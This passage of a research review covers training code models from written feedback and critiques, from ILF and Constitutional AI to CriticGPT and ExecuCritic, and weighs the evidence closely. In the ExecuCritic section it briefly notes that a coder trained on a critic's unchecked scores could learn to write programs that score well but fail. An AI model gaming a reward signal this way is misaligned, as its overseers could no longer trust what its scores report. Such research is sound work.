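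Training on only 44 repairs made a large difference. For 61% of the tasks, at least one of the 30 refinements passed, so 78 tasks had a usable repair. Passing refinements of the same program tied for best, so the researchers chose one per task at random.

Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of CodeGen-Mono on the 78 refinements, with only the task descriptions as input. They considered only settings with at most five passes through the data and batches of at least 32, so the training was very light, with at most 15 updates to the model's weights.

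### Results on the test tasks

The table compares the final model with the original and with copies of the original fine-tuned on other programs for the same tasks. Each model wrote 30 programs for each of the 100 test tasks, without any feedback.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, one worked example in its prompt | 19% | 55% |
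| InstructGPT's repairs, two worked examples | 25% | 59% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| ILF refinements | 36% | 68% |

ILF raised pass@1 by ten points and pass@10 by nine. The gain in pass@10 suggests that the model learned to solve some tasks it had nearly always failed, as well as becoming more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve.

Training on MBPP's own solutions raised pass@10 but lowered pass@1, even though the solutions were correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that these programs were too unlike what the model would normally write. They measured this with perplexity, which is higher for text the model is less likely to produce. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent, on average, to choosing each token from 100 equally likely ones. A larger share of the MBPP solutions than of the human repairs or the ILF refinements had a perplexity above 100, although the three distributions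 looked similar overall.

This explanation is plausible because fine-tuning adjusts the model most strongly on tokens to which it assigns low probability. A repair of the model's own program leaves most of the text unchanged, so most of its tokens are already likely and the model learns mainly from the correction. In the program that adds the three lowest positive numbers, that would be the line that removes negatives and zero. When the model trains on an unfamiliar solution to the same task, it also learns surprising variable names and an unusual structure along with the logic. In the summarization study, refinements were likewise easier for GPT-3 to predict than human-written texts.

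### The lead over human repairs

Chen and colleagues say that ILF outperforms training on human repairs, but their evidence is a three-point difference in pass@1 on 100 tasks, and the two methods tied on pass@10. Three tasks going from never solved to always solved would produce the pass@1 difference. At a pass@1 of 36%, the standard error could be as large as 4.8 points, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise because all were tested on the same tasks, but the researchers report no error bars or repeated training runs.

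The ten-point gain over the original model is harder to attribute to chance. It is also more credible because the researchers didn't tune the training settings for ILF, as they did separately for each of the other fine-tuned models. They reused the settings that had worked best with MBPP's solutions, so better settings might have increased ILF's lead.

The result more fairly suggests that the refinement model's repairs were about as good for training as human ones. This would be useful if comments were cheaper to collect than repairs. However, the comparison disadvantaged the human repairs. Annotators had repaired all 128 programs in the training range, but the researchers used only the repairs for the 78 tasks where the refinement model had also succeeded. Anyone who had paid for 128 repairs would presumably train on all of them, and the other 50 came from tasks that were difficult even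 with a comment. Because the experiment compares two kinds of repair for the same tasks, it does not show whether annotators should spend their time on comments or on repairs.

### Whether the comments made the difference

Measuring the value of the comments would require knowing how many of the 78 repairs depended on a comment and whether training on those repairs improved the model more than training on other correct programs would have.

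The shuffled-comment test provides some evidence that comments help with repairs, since the original model repaired far fewer programs when the comments were about other code. But unrelated comments may mislead a model, and the study has no result for repairs without any comment, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The researchers also ran this test only on the original model. The refinement model, which wrote all 78 training examples, had learned from 44 human repairs and had 30 attempts at each task. It might have fixed some of the programs from the code alone. Chen and colleagues compare its 61% success rate with the original model's 0%, but they included only tasks where the original model had failed all 30 attempts, so its rate had to be 0%.

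Further attempts by the original model would probably have solved some of these tasks too. On HumanEval, Nijkamp and colleagues found that the success rate of CodeGen-Mono 6.1B rose from 42% with 10 attempts to 66% with 100. The unit tests could have identified the correct programs without any extra human work. The original model had already solved about two thirds of MBPP, and its passing programs were another source of training data that needed no extra human work, in a style the model already tended to produce.

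The study's ten-point gain can be attributed only to the procedure as a whole. The comments' share of it is unknown because the study lacks two comparisons. A model fine-tuned on the original model's own passing programs would show how much of the gain came from the tests alone. A model fine-tuned on refinements made without comments would show how much came from having a model that could repair code.

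ILF, which used human comments, scored 11 to 17 points higher than the InstructGPT versions, but the gap may have more to do with InstructGPT's style of code than with its feedback. In those versions, InstructGPT wrote the repairs as well as the comments. The same filter removed failing programs from the training data, so bad comments could only affect which tasks had repairs and how the repaired programs looked. InstructGPT also often wrote a correct repair after a wrong comment, which suggests that it was solving many of the tasks without relying on the comments.

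Chen and colleagues tried to make up for the lower quality of InstructGPT's feedback by using more of it, with 50, 100 and then 200 tasks. Pass rates rose modestly but never reached those of ILF. They contrast this with the 122 human comments ILF needed, of which 44 trained the refinement model and 78 led to training examples. The figure of 122 undercounts the human work, because annotators had to comment on 128 programs to get the 78 successful refinements, which brings the total to 172 comments.

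### Human comments and InstructGPT comments

To compare the two kinds of feedback, the researchers read 50 comments from each source and categorized them by subject. A comment could belong to more than one category.

| | Human | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (all comments) | 69 words | 24 words |
| Average number of bugs addressed | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Concerned logic | 30% | 46% |
| Concerned formatting | 36% | 14% |
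| Found nothing to correct | 0% | 14% |
| Unrelated to the program | 0% | 8% |

In one task, the program had to find the angle of a complex number, and the example input was `0` and `1j`, where `j` is Python's symbol for the square root of −1. The program combined them as `complex(0, 1j)`. Python multiplies the second value by `j` again, which gives −1 and the wrong angle. The annotator suggested replacing the comma with a plus sign so that the program would add the two values. InstructGPT's feedback was to use a different function, `atan2`, which doesn't accept complex numbers. It generated only the comment "The function works as intended" for another faulty program.

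Human comments were better on average than InstructGPT's, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers had already discarded human comments they judged incorrect, but did not filter InstructGPT's comments this way. This selection partly explains why none of the human comments were irrelevant. The researchers expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

The human comments were most often about formatting, possibly because the annotators could see all three tests, whereas the prompt contained only one. They could therefore tell the model that a function should return a tuple even if the description didn't make this clear. As in the experiment by Austin and colleagues, some of the feedback probably clarified the task instead of correcting the model's reasoning. Such feedback still helps the model produce a passing program, but a requirement specific to one task is less likely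 to help with others.

The refinement model's success rate fell steadily as the number of bugs addressed in a comment rose from one to five. Chen and colleagues suggest splitting such comments into steps and applying them one at a time, in line with the finding that CodeGen models follow instructions better over several turns. Programs with more bugs may also be harder to fix regardless of how the comments are written, because they need more changes and a single remaining error is enough to fail the tests.

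### What the annotations cost

Annotators earned an average of $23 per sample and took an average of 27 minutes. A tenth of the samples took four minutes or less, and another tenth took 43 minutes or more. All 195 samples together cost about $4,500 and took 88 hours. The training didn't use 23 of them. The other 172 cost about $4,000 and took 77 hours, or roughly $51 and one hour of human work for each of the 78 final training examples. Samples that failed the quality checks may have added to the cost.

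These figures cover choosing a program, writing the comment and repairing the code. The researchers didn't time the steps separately, so they couldn't confirm their assumption that commenting takes less work than repairing. For short MBPP programs, commenting may save as little work as it did for summaries, since an annotator who understands a bug well enough to explain it has already done much of the work of fixing it.

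Chen and colleagues note that applying ILF to another model or kind of task requires new comments, though they think training on one dataset might improve performance on similar ones. They tested one model on one benchmark, with only one round of training.

### The claim of sample efficiency

Chen and colleagues call ILF "remarkably sample-efficient" because 78 examples were enough to improve the model. They also conclude that learning from written feedback is more sample-efficient than training only on demonstrations. But in their post *Imitation Learning from Language Feedback*, they write that they did not demonstrate higher sample efficiency.

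The two statements may concern different comparisons. The passage in the post is about making reinforcement learning more sample-efficient, and neither paper trained a model with reinforcement learning. The code paper compares ILF with demonstrations. With 78 examples each, training on ILF's output worked much better than training on MBPP's solutions, but training on human repairs, which are also demonstrations, worked almost as well as ILF. Counting only the final examples also leaves out the 44 repairs and 128 comments used to produce them.

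The code study shows that a small dataset can produce a noticeable gain, but the claim that comments achieve this with less data than demonstrations remains weakly supported. A convincing test would train each method on different amounts of human work and compare how performance rises. The study varied the amount of InstructGPT feedback, but it used only one amount of human feedback.

### Changes in the 2024 journal version

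The journal article combines the code experiment with the summarization study and keeps the original code results, but its abstract uses a different baseline. In the 2023 abstract, Chen and colleagues reported a gain of ten points over the original model. In the 2024 abstract, they report an improvement from 22% to 36% over the model fine-tuned on MBPP's solutions. That model did worse than the original, so the gain looks larger. The article still includes the comparison with the original model, from 26% to 36%.

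The labels in the results table also changed. In 2023, both MBPP's solutions and the human repairs were labeled "gold standards". The article calls MBPP's solutions a baseline and keeps "gold standard" for the human repairs, on the grounds that such repairs aren't usually available in practice.

A new appendix reports a test of whether ILF needs a specially trained refinement model. The researchers gave the human comments to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, with two worked examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned CodeGen-Mono on the resulting refinements.

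| Who repaired the programs, using human comments | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| The refinement model trained on 44 repairs | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 65% |

All three versions improved on the original model, so ILF can work without human repairs to train a refinement model. The article describes all three as comparable to training on human repairs, which gave 33%. By that standard, ILF's 36% is also comparable to 33%, although the abstract says that ILF outperforms training on human repairs. GPT-4 was by far the best of the three at programming, but its repairs led to the lowest score. This fits the idea that once the tests have removed incorrect programs, a repair's resemblance to the model's own code matters more than the skill of whoever wrote it, but differences of two to four points could also be noise.

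The appendix also contains the closest comparison in either version between human and model-written comments. Repairs by GPT-3.5-turbo from human comments led to a pass@1 of 34%, compared with 25% for repairs by InstructGPT from its own comments, with two worked examples in both cases. However, GPT-3.5-turbo was a newer model and may have written better repairs regardless of the comments. The researchers didn't have it repair the same programs from its own comments or without comments.

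## Feedback written by models and interpreters, 2022 to 2024

ILF's code experiment took about an hour of human work for each of its 78 training examples, so researchers had good reason to try feedback from models and interpreters instead. Chen and colleagues got worse results when they replaced their annotators with InstructGPT, but other groups were trying different models and methods.

### Critiques that help people find flaws

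In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) used model-written critiques to help human evaluators instead of replacing them. The task was to summarize one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Labelers wrote summaries, critiques and refinements. They also judged whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the setting was a video game. The critique identified the omission, and the refinement corrected it. The researchers fine-tuned one model on all of these tasks together.

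They then asked labelers to find flaws in new summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore them. The assisted labelers found about 50% more flaws in slightly more time. When the model had written the summary, assisted labelers found at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted labelers.

Labelers might have accepted bad suggestions, so the researchers also had people write summaries and hide a flaw in each. Assisted labelers found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques to be valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted labelers.

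The critiques were less clearly useful for improving the model's own summaries. Refining with a critique beat refining without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing several refinements without critiques and picking the best seemed to work at least as well, although the results were noisy. Small models couldn't improve their summaries with or without critiques.

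### The gap between detecting a flaw and describing it

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model could describe all the flaws it could detect. They generated two summaries of the same text and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the first method picks better summaries, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't describe.

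This was the case for summarization, and the gap didn't shrink as models got larger. The researchers found a similar gap on a logic task but the reverse on addition and reading comprehension. They also suggest that a model may recognize the style of a labeler whose summaries often have flaws, and so correctly suspect a flaw without knowing what it is.

The result complicates the argument that text carries more information than a score, because a model's critique may omit information that its yes-or-no judgement reflects.

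### The critique stage of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers using 16 written principles, with no human comments and no human labels of which answers were harmful. Only the first of the method's two stages trains on revisions made from written feedback.

The first stage is close to ILF with model-written comments:

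1. A model that earlier training has made helpful, but not harmless, answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response.
2. The same model critiques its answer according to a randomly chosen principle.
3. It revises the answer using the critique. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat, for four revisions in total.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pre-trained model to give the revised answers in response to the original prompt alone.

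In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the first answer recommends an app. The critique is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and the revision advises against it for those reasons.

In this stage, the researchers trained on the revisions from all four rounds instead of selecting the best one as ILF does. Four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts produced more than 730,000 revised answers, a scale that would be impractical with human comments. The researchers also added ordinary helpful answers to the training data to keep the model useful.

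The second stage uses comparisons instead of critiques. A model chooses which of two answers better follows a principle. These choices replace human comparisons of harmlessness, and the rest of the stage is ordinary RLHF. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more harmless than the model from the first stage, so Constitutional AI's overall success is not evidence that critiques alone are enough.

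Bai and colleagues also had models revise their answers without writing critiques first, to test whether the first stage needed them. According to a reward model's scores, critiques improved the revisions of small models but made little difference for large ones. When the researchers read critiques by their 52-billion-parameter model, they found that many were inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. The model may not have needed an accurate critique because it was already instructed to remove harmful content when revising. The researchers kept the critiques mainly because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

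### Training on error messages

For code, an interpreter can supply feedback automatically. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *LETI*, trained two smaller versions of Chen and colleagues' model, CodeGen-Mono, with 350 million and 2 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote 128 programs for each of 374 MBPP tasks and a Python interpreter ran them against the tests. The researchers turned every program into a training text with the following parts, in this order:

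1. A marker that means "good" if the program passed and "bad" if it failed.
2. The error message and stack trace (a record of where in the code the error occurred), for failed programs only.
3. The task description.
4. The program.

The model trained to predict these texts, so it learned which kinds of program go with which errors. This reverses the forward prediction of the early dialogue systems, which learned to predict the feedback from the answer. To generate new programs, the researchers started the prompt with the "good" marker, which makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. LETI needs no refinements or reference solutions, and it can learn from both failed and successful programs. The researchers also continued the model's original training on ordinary Python code to preserve its other abilities.

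The table shows the larger model's best results on the MBPP test tasks.

| Training | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Pass/fail markers only | 18.5% |
| Pass/fail markers and error messages | 28.0% |

Error messages added more than nine points, but much of the improvement was in formatting. Before training, 65% of the model's programs failed with syntax errors, mainly because the researchers had not removed irrelevant text from its output. With the automatic clean-up that studies of code models usually apply, LETI raised the model's score only from 26.9% to 29.5%.

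The remaining errors show what the model could learn from the messages. With the clean-up, failures caused by undefined names fell from 10% of programs to 1%, but the number of programs that ran and gave a wrong answer rose from 3,835 to 4,376 out of 8,000. A message about an undefined name identifies the fault, whereas Wang and colleagues consider the message for a wrong answer equivalent to a pass/fail label.

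They also tested the larger model on HumanEval, with the clean-up but no further training. The original model's pass@1 was 23.7%, compared with 21.6% after training with error messages and 19.9% after training with only the markers. The messages again helped, but they didn't prevent a loss on unfamiliar tasks.

When trained on only 128 tasks, the larger model improved 2.7 times as fast per round with error messages as without them. The smaller model improved more slowly with the messages, perhaps because it couldn't use them.

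### Repairing a program or starting again

In self-repair, a model reads its failed program and the error message, explains what went wrong and writes a new version. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares this with using the same budget to write more programs from scratch. The study involved no training, but it tests how well models can write the critiques and refinements that methods such as ILF train on.

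Whether self-repair helped depended on the model and on how it divided its attempts between new programs and repairs. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection that includes interview and competition questions, GPT-4 did about 5% better (in relative terms) when it wrote ten programs and repaired each once than when it wrote 20 from scratch. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each, it did about 3% worse than with 22 fresh programs. Varied first attempts mattered more than repeated repairs of the same ones. GPT-3.5 gained little from self-repair on these problems.

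Feedback from stronger models made repair much more effective. On HumanEval, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code Llama succeeded in 9% of its repairs with its own feedback, 20% with feedback from GPT-3.5 and 39% with feedback from GPT-4. However, a stronger model's explanation may include part of the solution as well as a better diagnosis.

Olausson and colleagues then compared GPT-4's feedback with feedback from 16 people, nearly all graduate students. The participants commented on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, and GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each comment.

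| Difficulty | Repairs passing with GPT-4's comments | With human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 43% | 62% |
| Interview | 19% | 46% |
| Competition | 4% | 15% |
| All | 33% | 53% |

The researchers judged 32 of 80 GPT-4 comments to be obviously wrong, compared with 7 of 80 human comments. The human participants expressed uncertainty in seven comments, and GPT-4 in none. The participants could read two of GPT-4's explanations when they wrote their own, so the results don't show how well people would do without a model's help.

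A single comment could determine whether repairs passed. For one program, all 25 repairs passed with one of GPT-4's comments and none passed with the other. The same was true of the two human comments on that program.

A correct error message can still lead to a false diagnosis, as happened with one of the vote-counting programs in the study. The task was to name the candidate with more votes than any other, but the program also required the winner to have more than half of all votes. In the test, the leading candidate had four votes out of 11 and nobody else had more than two. The message showed that the program had failed to name the winner. GPT-4's comment proposed also accepting a candidate with exactly half of the votes, but the program would still have failed, because four is less than half of 11.

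### Self-repair with later models

Newer models are better at repair. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. When given up to four rounds to repair their code using error messages, all seven improved by 16 to 30 points on a version of MBPP. They repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of wrong answers, which fits LETI's finding that error messages are most useful when they identify the fault.

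Those gains are relative to a single attempt, so some of them may come from the extra attempts. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) separated the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts in small Qwen2.5-Coder models. After a failure, each model had up to eight more attempts under one of four conditions. The table shows the share of 378 MBPP tasks that each model eventually solved.

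| What the model saw when it tried again | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was incorrect | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they started afresh. The test output gave the failing input, the expected value and the actual value, but it did not help significantly more than the bare notice at any model size. Verma attributes the results to anchoring. Between 33% and 68% of the attempts made after seeing the failed program were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of the fresh attempts. Across two model families, seeing a failed program did less harm to models that solved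 more tasks on their first attempt. At 7 billion parameters, the differences from starting afresh were no longer statistically significant.

Without the comparison with fresh attempts, feedback would have seemed to help even the smallest model, which solved only 56.6% of tasks on its first attempt. Arimbur also compared repair with fresh attempts and found that repair had a greater advantage in more capable models. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another study of small code models, notes that the evidence for feedback comes mainly from stronger models or from models trained to use it. Olausson and colleagues' doubts about self-repair therefore still apply to small models, but less to capable ones.

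### CriticGPT and invented bugs

GPT-4's frequent misdiagnoses were a reason to train models specifically to write critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques that would help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF.

A rater who can't find the bugs in a program can't reliably tell which critique of it is best. To train CriticGPT, researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, already knowing at least one fault that a good critique should mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then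 used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors then compared critiques of new programs without knowing the source of each critique. Some programs had inserted bugs, and others had natural bugs that ChatGPT had made and a human rater had caught.

| Comparison | Kind of bug | Preference for the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | Inserted | Over 80% |
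| CriticGPT against people | Natural | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |
| People helped by CriticGPT against people alone | Natural | 60.4% |

The lower figures for natural bugs are probably a better guide to ordinary use. CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs and learned not to report kinds of error that were rare among them. But people had an advantage on the natural bugs, because a person had already noticed each one.

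The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker performance mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in knowledge (for example, of particular Python libraries) and the difficulty of the bugs.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. In one task, a program had to open files only if they were inside a directory called `/safedir`, and the program checked whether the file's path started with that name. CriticGPT correctly reported that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. In the same critique, it also listed as a problem that the program opened files only for reading, although the task didn't ask for anything else.

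Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false or trivial complaints. To control this trade-off, the researchers generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

Raising λ favours longer critiques, which find more real bugs but also invent more. The researchers didn't know which balance between the two would be best for RLHF. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, but they still invented more than people working without it. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of the critic, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after reading about invented bugs.

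On competition problems, the researchers used a single critique per program from an early critic. Contractors had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution without running either, and the critiques didn't make them significantly more accurate.

McAleese and colleagues also examined the gap that Saunders and colleagues had measured, and found a different pattern. They trained classifiers to give a yes-or-no judgement of whether a program contained an inserted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the bug about 54% of the time.

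The researchers did not train a code-writing model using these critiques, because running the full process with and without them would have been too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data. Their results show that models can write useful critiques, but not how much a model learns from them.

### Comparing the sources of feedback

The error rates below come from Olausson and colleagues and the time per critique from McAleese and colleagues.

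| Source | Correctness | Cost | What it can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Accurate about what happened, but may not identify the cause | A little computing time | The program's behaviour on the available tests |
| Model (GPT-4) | 40% of comments obviously wrong | Computing time to generate text | The task, the program and anything else in the prompt |
| Person | 9% of comments obviously wrong | About 50 minutes per critique | The same, plus documentation and experiments with the code |

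An interpreter can report only the faults that a test triggers. The `/safedir` program would pass its tests unless one of them used a directory with a similar name. A model can find this weakness by reading the code, but if it only reads the code, it can't check whether its criticism is true.

Later reviewers combine model-written feedback with running code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a successor to CriticGPT. They say CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical deployment. They found that GPT-5 caught more of the critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. The other comments weren't necessarily wrong, since a programmer may ignore a correct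 comment about a minor problem.

Trębacz and colleagues made the deployed reviewer cautious, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They accept more false alarms from the automated checks used in training so that those checks catch more mistakes.

The effect of a false critique on training also depends on the method. Constitutional AI's first stage had no filter comparable to the unit tests in ILF for code, so revisions based on inaccurate critiques went into the training data.

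## Training coding models to write critiques, 2025 to 2026

ILF and the first stage of Constitutional AI use critiques to produce better answers, then train the model only on those answers. In 2025, several groups began training models to write critiques.

Training a coding model to critique programs may make it better at writing them. Alternatively, a separate critic model can score the coder's programs while the coder trains. A trained critic can also give a coder feedback that may improve the final program without changing the coder's weights.

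### Critique fine-tuning

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to critique answers to questions mostly about mathematics and science, not code. They took 50,000 questions from educational websites, with answers that other models had extracted and rewritten but not checked. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a critique of every answer and judged about 56% of the answers correct. The researchers then fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to produce the critique from the question and answer. In the tests, the models answered new questions without writing critiques.

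This resembles Weston's forward prediction, except that the model predicts critiques instead of a teacher's replies. Predicting critiques was the only task here, while other methods use it as a side task.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from Alibaba.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.8% |
| The original answers | 35.1% |
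| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 50.4% |
| Critiques by GPT-4o-mini | 52.0% |
| Short critiques by GPT-4o | 55.2% |
| Critiques by GPT-4o | 57.1% |

A model trained on GPT-4o's critiques could improve by absorbing the mathematical knowledge in them, rather than by practising critique. Training on GPT-4o's own answers controls for this, and training on the critiques gave scores 6.7 points higher. Even critiques by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, gave slightly better results than GPT-4o's answers. The critiques were also longer than the answers, which gave the model more text to learn from, but critiques of about the same length as ordinary answers still gave a 4.8-point advantage. These controls provide stronger evidence than the ILF experiments that the critiques themselves helped.

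The advantage was 3.5 points for DeepSeek-Math-7B and more than ten for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Training on GPT-4o's answers slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy, so part of the advantage of critiques for that model reflects how poorly imitation worked. The averages are noisy because one of the six benchmarks has only 30 questions but counts as much as the others.

The researchers read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found errors in about 20%. Training can evidently work even when some critiques are wrong, but results were better with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o-mini, which suggests that the quality of the critiques matters. Adding 50,000 high-quality worked solutions to the critiques lowered average accuracy to 54.8%.

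Wang and colleagues also compared their model with an open replication of DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning. The two had similar accuracy, but the replication used 1,152 GPU-hours and critique fine-tuning used eight. The eight GPU-hours exclude the computation GPT-4o needed to write 50,000 critiques.

### Critique-Coder

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to code in *Critique-Coder*, without using a stronger teacher. They trained 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on about 23,000 programming questions with up to 30 tests each.

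For 80% of the questions, the training was ordinary RLVR, with the share of tests passed as the reward. For the other 20%, the model received a question with a finished program, reasoned about whether the program was correct, and ended with a verdict of true or false. The reward was 1 if the verdict matched the test results and 0 if not. GRPO used both kinds of reward to update the same model.

Critique-Coder adds critique writing to RLVR as a new task, but its reward doesn't depend on the reasons a critique gives. A model that rejects a faulty program for the wrong reason gets the same reward as one that finds the bug. Each attempt also yields at most one bit of information, so the argument that comments carry more information than scores doesn't apply.

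The verdicts were also somewhat unreliable. Correct programs sometimes ran out of time on slow tests, so the researchers counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. The faulty program that adds the three lowest positive numbers would therefore count as correct if fewer than a fifth of its tests exposed the bug, and a model that spotted the bug would receive no reward.

The table shows the average of five scores on coding benchmarks.

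| Share of questions used for critiques | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 44.8 | 48.0 |
| 0% (ordinary RLVR) | 45.7 | 49.8 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 51.5 |
| 50% | 46.2 | – |
| 100% | 44.5 | – |

Using critiques for a fifth of the questions improved the model, but using them for all the questions left it slightly worse than before training. Ruan and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on critiques drifts towards judging programs instead of writing complete ones.

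The leads over ordinary RLVR are small, at 1.5 and 1.7 points, and are reported without error bars. The researchers used one of the benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, to choose which version of each model to keep, which could have inflated the scores on that benchmark. Excluding LiveCodeBench, the leads are still about 1.2 and 1.9 points. On four sets of logic puzzles that involved no code, the 4-billion-parameter model's lead was larger, at 4.0 points.

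A stronger teacher can't explain these gains, because the programs to criticize came from a model that solved 32% of the training questions on its first attempt, compared with 44% for Qwen3-4B before training. However, Ruan and colleagues found that critique training made the model reason longer before answering. When they forced the 4-billion-parameter model to reason even longer, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 59.0% to 62.0%. Some of its 2.4-point lead over ordinary RLVR on that benchmark could therefore come from longer reasoning, and the study didn't compare the two methods at equal length.

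Ruan and colleagues also tested whether the model could use its judgement to choose among its own programs. The model wrote ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem and 64 critiques of each program, and the researchers took the program with the most favourable verdicts as the answer. This did not improve results. They argue that the model applies its training as it reasons, before it has a finished program. The longer reasoning fits this explanation, but a model that had become a much better judge of code should also have been better at choosing among programs.

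### ExecuCritic and the agreement check

In *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026), the coder and the critic are separate. They share a base model whose weights stay frozen, and each has its own adapter, a small set of additional weights that training can change. Both learn from the same programs:

1. The coder writes eight programs for a task, and the tests give each one a 1 or a 0.
2. The critic reads each program, writes a short diagnosis and predicts whether the program passed. The probability it gives to "pass" is the program's score.
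3. The critic trains to predict the test results, to score passing programs above failing ones, and to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a faulty import.
4. The coder trains with GRPO, using an advantage that combines the test results with the critic's scores.

The combined advantage is

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

where *Aᵢ* is the ordinary advantage from the tests, *Sᵢ* is the critic's score standardized in the same way, and α is a constant, set to 0.5. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between the test results and the critic's scores for the eight programs. It is near 1 when the critic ranks the programs much as the tests do, and near zero when the two are unrelated.

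Suppose one of eight programs passes. Ordinary GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65 and each failing program −0.38, however close that program was to being correct. Say the critic scores the passing program 0.9, one failing program 0.6 and the other six 0.1. Then ρ is about 0.76, and the advantages become 3.47, 0.06 and −0.59. Training now discourages the six poor programs more strongly and has almost no effect on the nearly correct one.

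The critic may misjudge the near miss, and a coder trained on unchecked scores could learn to write programs that score well but fail. The factor ρ limits this risk by tying the critic's influence on each task to how well it ranked programs with known results. Cao and He report that the correlation was only 0.18 at the start of joint training and rose to 0.71, so the scores had little influence until they became informative. If the correlation is negative, the formula reverses the critic's scores instead of ignoring them.

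This check also limits what the critic can contribute. When all eight programs fail, the results don't vary, so the correlation is undefined. The natural choice is to set it to zero, but that removes the critic's term, so the coder still learns nothing from tasks it always fails, where a comment could help most. The critic's score is used directly in the coder's training, but its written diagnosis is not. Like the test result, the score doesn't identify which line was wrong.

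With Qwen3-8B as the base model, ExecuCritic averaged 48.3% on six coding benchmarks, against 44.9% for RLVR without a critic. The gains held across three training runs. However, the 48.3% includes the critic's help after training. The critic ranks eight new programs, and the system runs the top three. If all three fail, the coder tries again with the critic's comment, for up to three rounds in total. Removing one component at a time gives some idea of what each contributes.

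| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.3% |
| Only one round of attempts after training | 46.9% |
| A reward model that gives a score without a diagnosis | 46.5% |
| Critic's scores always trusted (ρ = 1) | 46.0% |
| Critic's scores left out of the coder's training | 45.2% |
| RLVR without a critic | 44.9% |

Leaving the critic's scores out of the coder's training lowered performance by 3.1 points. This is the best evidence that the scores improved the coder itself and didn't only help it after training, though testing the trained coder without the critic would be more direct. The written diagnosis added 1.8 points, perhaps because writing it makes the critic's score more accurate, or because it gives the coder better advice for its next attempt.

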